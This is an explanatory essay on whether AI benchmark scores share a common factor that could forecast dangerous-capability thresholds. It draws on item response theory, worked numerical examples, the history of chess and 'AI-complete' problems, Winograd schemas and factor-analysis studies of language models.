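# Do AI milestones fall together? Whether benchmarks share one factor that predicts dangerous capability

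## What the question asks and how to state it exactly

An artificial intelligence (AI) milestone is a stated achievement that people use to mark the technology's progress, such as passing a bar exam, repairing a fault in a real software project, or breaking into a simulated company network. Many milestones are scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which researchers run many AI systems, called models, to compare the results. For example, FrontierMath contains hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains software faults that a model has to fix.

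As Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, users and policymakers want to know whether a model can do mathematics, because that determines whether it could file their taxes. Few people care about its score on any one mathematics test for its own sake, and that score can be misleading evidence of the ability. For example, *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a Second Thoughts blog post from the period of GPT-4, points out that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliable extended reasoning needed to practise law. The post proposes that a milestone should be clearly defined, indicate real effects on the economy and society, bear directly on the question of interest, and be impossible to meet by a shortcut or by accident. It concedes that most of its own proposed milestones fail at least one of these criteria.

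Some milestones come with a duty attached. A danger threshold is the level of a dangerous capability (an ability that could cause or enable severe harm, such as expert cyberattack or help in making biological weapons) at which a developer or regulator says that stronger safeguards are due. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, works with two such levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* itself, in the version of April 2025, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them while the company is still developing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, named the first model at the Critical level, for cybersecurity: with the right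 tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. (The definitions may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the framework was under revision.)

OpenAI recalled in August 2026 that it had first published the framework in December 2023, well before any model came near these levels, so that it could plan what to do when one did. Such planning benefits from knowing how far off the next threshold is. Direct tests of dangerous abilities are awkward to run, whereas ordinary benchmark scores are plentiful. If all milestones reflect one underlying ability, ordinary scores could be used to gauge dangerous abilities too. One could then look for a meta-milestone (not an established term), a single level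 of ability that, once crossed, would indicate that models have passed most other milestones or soon will. But some hard abilities might form a separate class that does not improve when the rest do, or improves at a different pace. Ordinary scores could then climb for years with no bearing on those abilities.

### Three claims in one sentence

"AI milestones fall together" can mean three things, and people often confuse them. The correlation claim is that models good at one test tend to be good at the others. The timing claim is that models pass the milestones at about the same time. The prediction claim is that whatever the tests share predicts when models will cross a danger threshold.

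A common factor is a single unobserved quantity for each model that accounts for most of the correlation among benchmark scores. Statisticians estimate it from a table of scores by factor analysis. There is some reason to expect such a factor in language models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesises that, because these models all first learn to predict internet text, that one objective dominates their performance on very different tests. However, a common factor need not be an ability. Kearns warns that it may merely stand in for model size. Release dates can also produce one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large collection of benchmark results, notes in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations when the results span a long period.

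The correlation claim can hold perfectly while the timing claim fails. Suppose ten models take a school algebra test and a set of olympiad problems, and both tests rank them in exactly the same order, giving a perfect rank correlation of 1. The mid-ranked models may already have nearly full marks in algebra while the best model solves only one olympiad problem in fifty, and years may pass before any model solves half of them. Rank correlations, such as those Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports, measure how similarly two tests order the models, so they can't show when a model will reach a given score. Milestones can also fall in the same month without any correlation between the abilities involved, because two teams working separately happened to finish together.

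The prediction claim requires more than either of the others. The dangerous task must depend on the common factor, forecasters must know how much of the factor the task requires, and the factor must keep growing at a predictable rate. Even then, the forecast is of an ability, while declaring that a model has crossed a threshold is a judgment. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By 1 September, it had more evidence from further evaluations and believed that the model met the threshold, though the model's ability may not have changed.

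### Ability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory, a framework from the psychological testing of people that AI researchers have taken over, makes the difference between order and timing exact. It gives the probability that a model succeeds at a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the slope. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which a model succeeds half the time. The slope sets how abruptly success goes from unlikely to likely around that point. Epoch AI explains that where its own fitted curves are steep, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot and models soon saturate the benchmark. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes the simplest version of the theory as one that fixes the slope at 1 for every task and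 estimates only abilities and difficulties.

θ and b cannot be observed directly, so researchers estimate them together by finding the abilities and difficulties that best account for a table of which models solved which tasks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that difficulty should depend on how capable the models that fail a task are, as well as on how many fail, so a simple failure rate is not enough to define b. *Position* (2025) stresses that θ is a parameter inside a particular account of how answers arise, and that confusing it with the percentage of correct answers leads to misreadings. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply the same curve to whole benchmarks, with the average score in place of the probability. They say that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, but they assume that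 it can for simplicity.

Suppose the best current model has θ = 2 and every task has slope a = 2. For a milestone with b = 1, the exponent is −2 × (2 − 1) = −2. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135, the probability of success is 1/1.135, or about 88%. For a milestone with b = 4, the exponent is +4, exp(4) is about 54.6, and the probability is 1/55.6, or about 2%. If θ rises by 1 a year, it will reach 4 in two years, when the probability of success on the harder milestone will be 50%. The easier one reached 50% a year ago. Both probabilities rise whenever θ rises, so any set of models has the same ranking on both tests, even though the best models reach 50% on them three years apart.

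Under the formula, success on the harder milestone rises from 2% today to 12% in one year and 50% in two. A straight line through the first two figures would give only 22% in two years.

The scale for θ and b has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying every θ and b by ten and dividing every slope by ten changes no probability, and neither does adding five to every θ and b. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one old benchmark at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The forecast date is the same under any such rescaling, because it depends only on the gap between b and θ relative to the yearly gain. It is less clear what "a rise of 1 a year" means. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the intervals on such a scale to IQ points. The step from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in cleverness as the step from 85 to 100, and the two look equal because of modelling assumptions.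 A forecast by extrapolation therefore assumes steady growth on a scale produced by the fit, over a range that no model has yet reached.

### A second ability that does not rise

So far every task has depended on the same ability, θ. Suppose instead that models have two abilities, θ₁, which rises by 1 a year as before, and θ₂, which stays at 0. Performance on a task that uses both depends on how they combine. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main options as it examines whether gaps in models' planning skills reflect differences in difficulty or in kind.

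One option is to add the abilities before applying the curve, replacing θ with θ₁ + θ₂. Psychometricians call this form compensatory, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) illustrates it with sound and image, where one can fill in when noise spoils the other. Under this form, a stagnant θ₂ only delays success. If the task needs a sum of 6, a model reaches it in four years through growth in θ₁ alone.

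The other option gives each ability its own curve and multiplies the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ₂ − b₂)))

This is the non-compensatory form. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) explains that success is likely in the additive form when either skill is high, but in the product form only when both are. An intruder who finds every flaw in a network but sets off every alarm gets caught, because skill at finding flaws does not make up for a lack of stealth.

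Take a milestone with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2, again with slopes of 2. The part for θ₂ comes to 1/(1 + exp(4)), about 1.8%, and it stays there. The part for θ₁ can never exceed 1, so the product can never exceed 1.8%, however far θ₁ climbs. Over the years the three milestones run like this:

| Year | θ (or θ₁) | One ability, b = 1 | One ability, b = 4 | Both abilities, θ₂ flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
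| Now | 2 | 88% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| In 1 year | 3 | 98% | 12% | 1.8% |
| In 2 years | 4 | 99.8% | 50% | 1.8% |
| In 3 years | 5 | over 99.9% | 88% | 1.8% |

The last milestone gets no date. A flat second ability does not always have this effect. If θ₂ were above b₂, its factor in the product would exceed one half and the milestone would eventually fall. A task that depends only on θ₂ gets no date under either form. In the row for the present, the milestone that is two years away stands at 1.8% and the one that never arrives stands at 1.6%, a difference too small for any realistic test to detect.

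### Further along the same axis, or on another axis

A task that is "out of reach" may therefore lie either further along the same axis, in the direction models are already moving, or on another axis, along which they are not moving.

To predict when models will manage a harder task, the forecaster estimates the task's difficulty and how fast θ is growing, then divides the gap between the difficulty and the current θ by that rate. Estimating the difficulty is usually the problem, because nearly all models score close to zero on new benchmarks, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method therefore overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, which would make the forecast dates too late.

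Growth in θ doesn't help forecast a task on another axis, so the forecaster needs a separate trend for the second ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) takes this approach, fitting several skills and extrapolating each one separately. Ho and colleagues likewise advise anyone forecasting a single benchmark to check first whether it involves a dimension of its own, in which case extrapolating that benchmark's own scores may work better. If the second ability has been flat, there is no trend to extend, and the forecaster can only guess when somebody will find a new method or decide to train for the missing skill. "No date" in the table refers only to θ₁. It doesn't mean the task will stay unsolved, since θ₂ could start to rise next month.

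Today's failures look alike in both cases, but easier versions of the same task can help distinguish them. If success on these rises with general ability θ, the full task probably lies further along the same axis, whereas flat results as θ rises suggest another axis. Researchers can also vary the models themselves. Huang and colleagues reason that if there is a single ability, larger models and longer reasoning should improve results on every task, so they vary both and check whether some tasks lag. They then fit statistical models with one to four abilities, in additive and product form, and compare them by how well they predict held-out answers and by measures that penalise extra parameters. The penalty matters because additional abilities nearly always improve the fit to the data used for fitting.

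Reversals of order are harder to explain away. If A beats B on one test by more than chance and B beats A on another, no single θ can reproduce both results. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* starts from a reversal between people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. This doesn't settle whether models, compared only with one another, line up along one axis.

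Correlations help once the researcher has removed what release date and model size alone would predict. If dangerous tasks then correlate with one another but no longer with general benchmarks, they may reflect a separate factor. If they still correlate with general benchmarks, that is weaker evidence of a single shared factor than it looks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* explains that scores would look nearly the same in a "deep" world, where one ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, and in a "contingent" world, where developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. In a contingent world, however, a dangerous ability that nobody trains for could lag far behind the general capability index, or catch up quickly once somebody trains for it. Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something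 unusual and absent from the training data, then checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. Outsiders would struggle to do this because they don't know what models saw in training, and so can't say what would count as unusual for them.

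## Chess and the idea of "AI-complete" problems

The hope that one milestone could stand for many goes back to the first decade of AI research. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, turned to chess in a 1958 paper. Anyone who devised a successful chess machine, they wrote, "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, credits the sentence to a 1973 paper by Simon and William Chase, but it was already in the 1958 one.)

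They reasoned that because skill at chess seemed to go with intelligence in people, a machine that played well should be intelligent too. Ensmenger recounts that chess had long been seen as the height of intellectual life, and that most people took skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. Computer firms of the 1950s and 1960s even looked for chess players when they hired programmers. Newell and Simon also required the machine to choose its moves for the right reasons, by simulating human thought, but later discussions often left out this condition.

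### What a reduction does

By the 1980s, researchers were calling some problems "AI-complete", meaning that solving one would mean solving the rest. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. Erik Mueller made the boldest version of the claim in his 1987 dissertation on programs that daydream, writing that if we could solve any one AI problem, we could solve all the others. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), quotes a more cautious entry from the 1991 Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang. Its examples are seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. According to the entry, these may look like self-contained problems, but every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context they seemed to require.

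The analogy to NP-completeness is ambitious, because NP-completeness is established by proof. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer.

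Whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match can be restated as a question about true-or-false statements. Each country gets three statements, such as "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue". The conditions are that at least one of the three is true for every country, and that no two neighbours share a colour. All the conditions can hold together exactly when the map has such a colouring. A program that decides whether sets of true-or-false conditions can hold together (the satisfiability problem) can therefore answer this question about maps, even if its programmer never thought about maps. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, and Richard Karp extended the result to a list of 21 problems the following year. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem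 in NP.

This guarantee holds no matter how the algorithm works. Even if its methods suit only satisfiability, the reduction still converts its answers into map colourings. AI researchers had no comparable reductions between their problems. Nobody knew how to turn a Russian paragraph into a chess position whose best move would reveal the English translation. The term "AI-complete" expressed a guess that the hard problems shared a core, so that any method good enough for one would have to contain what the others needed.

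Yampolskiy tries to supply the missing reductions. He imagines a function, the Human Oracle, that takes a string of text and returns whatever answer all human minds combined could give. An AI problem is any problem this oracle can solve. An AI problem is AI-complete if every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time. His first example is the Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden party and tries to tell whether it is human. Any AI problem can be converted into a Turing test because the judge can pose the problem as a question and read the solution off the reply. He then argues that question answering is AI-complete, because a machine that answers questions as people do could pass the Turing test, as long as a question may refer to earlier ones. It follows that speech understanding is also AI-complete, because text-to-speech software can turn written questions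 into spoken ones.

Chess is not AI-complete, because a board cannot hold enough information to encode an arbitrary question. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. Even if impossible positions count, a board can hold only about 237 bits, or some 30 characters of plain text.

Reducing other problems to the Turing test is less useful to a forecaster than it seems. The Turing test is complete because the judge may ask anything, so passing it already means having solved all the other problems. The reduction also has a gap. A machine asked for a proof that only five living mathematicians could produce can reply "no idea", as nearly any human would, and still pass for human. The reduction works only if the judge insists on the best answer that any human could give. Finally, a reduction assumes a solver that is right on every instance. Real systems score about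 90% on a finite list of questions, and a reduction could easily produce questions unlike any on the list.

### How Deep Blue won

On 11 May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. It used the minimax algorithm, which the mathematician Claude Shannon had described in 1950. The program lists the available moves, then the opponent's replies, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the position at the end of each line with a formula, which might give one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen, plus something for control of important squares. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. No computer could follow every line to the end of the game, because the number of positions in a typical master-level game is, by Ensmenger's estimate, about 10¹³⁴.

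Shannon preferred a program that would examine only the promising lines, as strong players do. But minimax was easy to program, hard to break and stronger on every new generation of hardware, and by the 1970s it had replaced nearly every other approach. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second on 480 custom chips. According to the research that Ensmenger cites, human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely on recognising patterns.

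Almost none of this helped with translation or vision. Minimax also suits draughts and similar games, but it did poorly even at Go, where each turn offers far more moves. Ensmenger concludes that it had "limited applicability to other problem domains". John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, compared computer chess to geneticists spending decades breeding fruit flies for racing, after which "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* also quotes him as saying that chess requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others". On that view, even a machine that played as people do would have shown only some of the mechanisms of intelligence, and Deep Blue played without using most of those.

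The mistake in 1958 was to assume that a correlation found in people would also hold in machines. Any link between chess and other abilities in people comes from how human minds work, so it is no evidence about a machine built on other principles. In the notation of item response theory, Deep Blue succeeded at a task with a very high difficulty *b* without having a high general ability θ. The formula doesn't describe Deep Blue because it applies only to systems that draw on θ for the task.

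Defenders of Newell and Simon can correctly reply that Deep Blue never met their condition, because it did not reason like a person. But requiring humanlike reasoning takes away most of the milestone's value, because finding out how a chess program reasons is a research project in itself, while anyone can see who won a match.

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a later program with a more general method. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no human-made scoring formula, and succeeded at all three. But each game needed its own training run, and the method relied on exact rules and a clear winner, which most human work lacks.

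### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and without knowing how. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

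Anyone who ranked milestones by their difficulty for people would therefore have got the order badly wrong. They would have expected a machine to pick a bishop off a cluttered table long before one could beat Kasparov, but when Deep Blue beat him in 1997, one of its developers sat at the board and moved its pieces by hand.

When Moravec was writing, many AI programs still consisted of rules written by people, and it is hard to write rules for a skill that nobody can put into words. Systems that learn from examples don't need those rules. By 2015, neural networks (programs that adjust millions of numbers to fit training examples) made fewer errors than a practised human at sorting the photographs of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, into a thousand categories. This falls far short of human vision, but the task was on the supposedly impossible side of Moravec's divide. What is hard for machines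 depends on how people build them, so the paradox cannot provide a lasting list of abilities that form a separate class.

### Translation arrives by itself

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that machines would never produce high-quality translations without human help. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A translator has to know that toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens, so "pen" must mean a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need an encyclopedia of such facts, and he considered the idea of giving it one absurd. Later writers called translation AI-complete for much the same reason, that translating everything well requires understanding everything. Yampolskiy lists translation as a candidate AI-complete problem but offers no proof.

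Specialized systems then achieved much of the milestone. In 2016 Google began moving its translation service to neural networks trained on very large numbers of sentences paired with their translations. The new translations were far more fluent, but the networks could not do anything else, such as answer a question about a paragraph they had just translated.

The design of such networks proved much more useful than the networks themselves. In 2017 Google researchers introduced a new one, the transformer, and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Nearly all large language models since then have used it. OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer of 2020 that had learned chiefly by predicting the next word of mostly English text, could translate after seeing a few examples in its instructions. A forecaster watching translation in 2017 would have been wrong to conclude that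 Google's translator was close to general intelligence, but right to suspect that something inside it would work elsewhere. (Even "solved" needs a qualification. The organisers of the field's main annual competition subtitled their 2024 findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet", where LLM stands for large language model and MT for machine translation.)

### The defeat of the Winograd schemas

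Common sense is another of Yampolskiy's candidates, and in 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern published a test that was supposed to require it. The solver must say what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. These puzzles are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published an early example. Because the two versions differ by a single word, the designers expected that a solver could not succeed by counting which words tend to occur together and would have to know how objects fit into containers.

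Guessing gives 50%. At a public contest in 2016, the best program scored 58% on related pronoun puzzles. By 2019, several systems had passed 90% on the original schemas. Davis and Morgenstern later wrote the test's history with Vid Kocijan and other colleagues, titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

One of those systems was RoBERTa, a model from Facebook that had learned by filling in words missing from text. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it further on WinoGrande, their collection of about 44,000 similar puzzles. It then scored 90% on the original schemas, though it could not hold a conversation or write an essay. On WinoGrande itself, it scored only 79%, against 94% for people. The researchers had filtered out many puzzles that could be solved by word association when they built WinoGrande, so some of RoBERTa's success on the original test may have come from such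 associations.

GPT-3 scored just under 90% a year later without any special training on the schemas. (OpenAI found that many of them had appeared in the model's training text, but the score on the rest was only slightly lower.) It could also translate, answer factual questions and write passable news articles. In OpenAI's tests it added two-digit numbers without error but got only about 9% of five-digit additions right, which is worse than a pocket calculator from the 1970s. Anyone who had taken the schemas as a meta-milestone would have expected AI to have mastered arithmetic long before then.

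Later models could do arithmetic and write working programs. The gap in 2020 therefore looks more like a difference in difficulty than a separate class of ability, though nobody could have inferred that from the Winograd score.

### Why the method matters

Passing one AI milestone is evidence about others only if the same method would also work on them. NP-complete problems don't have this limitation, because each can be reduced to any other, so an efficient algorithm for one can be used to solve them all efficiently. For AI milestones, most of the evidence about other tasks comes from how the system passed. RoBERTa and GPT-3 had nearly the same score on the same Winograd schemas, but RoBERTa had been trained on thousands of similar puzzles and GPT-3 had not, so GPT-3's result was much better evidence about other tasks. To interpret a milestone, one needs to know whether the developers built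 or trained the system for that test, and what else it can do without changes.

Many people would reply that chess is a poor guide to the present because language models are general in a way that chess programs never were. Deep Blue could not translate a letter, whereas a single language model can translate, resolve pronouns, explain a contract and repair software, all from instructions in plain English. This also fits the intuition behind "AI-complete" fairly well, because to predict text, a model had to learn much of what Bar-Hillel thought a translator would need, including the relative sizes of toy boxes and pens. Yampolskiy ranked programming as AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as any AI-complete problem. He noted in 2012 that no program could do it outside narrow domains, but language models now do it routinely.

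This is a good reply, and it means we can't dismiss a language model's milestones merely because Deep Blue's meant so little. But it does not establish that every ability improves along with the others. The tasks in question mostly involve text, and developers have plenty of examples of them or easy ways to check the answers. Developers can also train a general model for a particular skill. If they train it heavily on competition mathematics, its next mathematics score may be as poor a guide to its other abilities as RoBERTa's score on the schemas was. Enough training of that kind, across many skills, would produce Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

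## Factor analyses of language-model scores

Unlike Deep Blue, which could take only one test, a language model can take dozens. Public leaderboards list the scores of thousands of models, so researchers can check directly whether models that are good at one thing are good at others. Their main tool, factor analysis, comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and he proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, affected all the scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether that quantity exists in the mind or merely summarises the correlations, and researchers have now begun to disagree about the same question for machines.

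### A worked example

Suppose that eight models come out, one each quarter, and that each takes four tests. The scores below are invented and in per cent.

| Model | Quarter | Algebra | Science | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 43 | 31 | 27 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 21 | 33 | 37 | 49 |
| C | 3 | 27 | 39 | 55 | 43 |
| D | 4 | 61 | 49 | 33 | 45 |
| E | 5 | 55 | 67 | 39 | 51 |
| F | 6 | 57 | 45 | 73 | 61 |
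| G | 7 | 63 | 51 | 67 | 79 |
| H | 8 | 73 | 85 | 69 | 57 |

The analyst first standardises the scores, subtracting each test's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with a wide spread of scores doesn't count for more than the others. Here every test has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 17, so Model A's 43 in algebra becomes −7/17, or −0.41.

The correlation between two tests is the average product of their standardised scores across all models. Algebra and science correlate at 0.75, as do coding and office work. Each academic test (algebra or science) correlates with each practical test (coding or office work) at 0.43. All six correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

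The third step is to extract factors. With a single factor, the assumption is that

z = λf + e

where z is a model's standardised score on a test, f is the model's level on the common factor, λ is the test's loading and e is whatever is peculiar to that test. If f also has a standard deviation of 1 and the e's are unrelated to f and to one another, any two tests should correlate at the product of their loadings. The analyst therefore looks for loadings whose products come close to the observed correlations. The best fit here is a loading of 0.73 for every test, which implies a correlation of 0.54 for every pair. That is too low for algebra with science and too high for algebra with coding.

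A second factor removes the misfit. Let every test load 0.77 on the first factor, and let the academic tests load 0.40 and the practical ones −0.40 on the second. Then algebra and science should correlate at 0.77² + 0.40², which is 0.75, and algebra and coding at 0.77² − 0.40², which is 0.43. (Real analyses need more than four tests, because with four the two-factor solution isn't unique.)

The first factor in these loadings can be read as general ability, and the second as a leaning towards academic or practical work. The same correlations can also be described by an academic factor and a practical factor, each with loadings of 0.87 on its own two tests and zero on the others, and a correlation of 0.58 between the two factors. Statisticians call the move from one description to the other a rotation. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so a paper that reports a general factor and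 a paper that reports several correlated ones may have found the same thing.

### How many factors to keep

Adding factors never makes the fit worse, so the analyst needs a rule for stopping. The most common one in this literature is parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965. It uses eigenvalues. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance across models that a weighted sum of the four standardised scores can have when the squares of the weights add up to 1. In the invented table, equal weights give the largest variance, 2.62. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with the first. Here that sum is academic scores minus practical ones, and its variance is 0.89.

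If four tests had nothing in common, all the eigenvalues would be about 1 in a huge sample, but in a small sample chance makes some of them larger. Horn's method repeats the calculation on many tables of random data of the same size, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds nearly all (usually 95%) of the random ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for eight models and four benchmarks by shuffling real scores, and found cut-offs of 2.44 for the first eigenvalue and 1.48 for the second. By these cut-offs, the invented table has one factor. The table was built with a split between academic and practical tests, but eight models are too few to establish it.

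The share of variance that a factor "explains" also depends on how it is calculated, and the studies below do not all use the same calculation. The same table yields four different percentages. The first principal component, a weighted sum of the test scores, accounts for 2.62 of a total variance of 4, or 65%. The one-factor model accounts for 54% of the total. In the two-factor solution, the first factor accounts for 79% of the common variance, meaning the variance that the tests share. If the analyst keeps only one factor, it accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition.

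### One factor or three

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyzed scores from a public repository of 3,862 models, of which 591 remained after near-copies were removed. Scores on the 12 tests had a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human mental abilities. Parallel analysis supported one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, as did the four-part structure that Ilić and Gignac had expected from theories of human intelligence. They settled on a model with a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the total variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

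The 12 tests Ilić and Gignac used were not very varied. Nine consisted of questions from a single collection of exams, MMLU, and the three composites of general and professional knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the narrow selection may have inflated the general factor and that it included no test of spatial ability.

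In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a suite of language tests. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and which together accounted for 82% of the variance. The factor model fitted badly, as one would expect with barely more language models than tasks.

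The studies disagree on the number of factors partly because they use different stopping rules. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which weighs the improvement in fit against the number of factors and doesn't involve random data. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) mentions another study that kept eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks. One of that study's rules was to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which is more lenient than Horn's parallel analysis when the sample is small. Parallel analysis can also keep more factors as the sample grows, because chance then produces smaller eigenvalues and weaker factors pass. It kept five factors in Kearns's sample of 4,395 models.

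The tests also differed, and HELM includes tasks that score a model only on how well it predicts the next piece of text. Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training to follow instructions tended to do worse on the language-modelling factor (a correlation of −0.50) and better on the reasoning factor (0.44). When a change in training improves one ability and worsens another, that is good evidence that the two are separate, and better evidence than the choice of a stopping rule. But few people care about raw text prediction, and a collection of exams would not have shown the split. The reasoning and comprehension factors correlated at 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above both.

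For forecasting, the exact count of factors may matter less than whether a few numbers per model are enough. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto showed that a few could be enough. As Kearns describes the method, they reduced a table of benchmark scores to a few principal components and used these in formulas that normally predict performance from a model's size. According to Zhu, the formulas also predicted how models would perform as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools. Forecasters of dangerous abilities need this kind of link, but it does not show what the components measure.

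### Taking out size and release date

To check how far a common factor merely stands in for size or release date, researchers predict each benchmark's scores from one of these alone, subtract the prediction, and analyse what remains. With release date, this is date adjustment:

score = α + β × date + remainder

In the invented table, every test rises by 6 points a quarter, and the trend line predicts a score of 29 for a model released in the first quarter. Model A is 14 points above the line in algebra, 2 above in science, 2 below in coding and 14 below in office work. Each model's deviations sum to zero. With the trend removed, algebra and science correlate at only 0.28, and the academic tests correlate with the practical ones at −0.64. The general factor disappears because, in this table, it came entirely from release date.

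Kearns studied 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles on which early language models did worse than people. For each subtask, he fitted a curve that predicts scores from a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Subtracting these predictions lowered the mean correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so model size accounted for part of the correlation, but most of it remained. However, parameter count is a rough measure of scale. It explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the subtask, and it doesn't reflect how much text a model learned from or how good that text was.

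Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion that disappears once the analysis includes model size. His results do not quite support this. In his plain analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. When he converted the scores to a logistic scale, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. Including size as well left that figure at 41%, so the drop came from the change of scale.

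Krakauer examined how the factor changed over time. His table has 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of its cells are empty, and only 19 models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks. Among those 19, the first principal component explains 90% of the variance, or 77% after date adjustment. The "fall" in his title is a drop in this share between periods, from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released between April and September 2024. Models kept improving throughout, but a single number described the differences between them less well. In his account, all abilities rose together in the earlier period because every laboratory was building larger networks and training them on more text. Then the laboratories began to specialise, for example in code or in longer reasoning, and their models diverged.

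Each of those periods includes only seven models, and the "rise" is based on only three models from before March 2023. Krakauer also gives a figure of 64% for the months after September 2024, but this comes from four models on four benchmarks, which he says is too few for parallel analysis. Parallel analysis did not keep a second factor in any of the groups he could test. The fall may also have occurred because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. This left the best models less room to pull ahead on the easier benchmarks, so chance differences would make up more of the remaining variation.

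Krakauer's evidence for hidden trade-offs, such as knowledge against coding, is weaker than it looks. After he removed the first component, the 10 correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and 7 were negative. But his five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. Any five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53).

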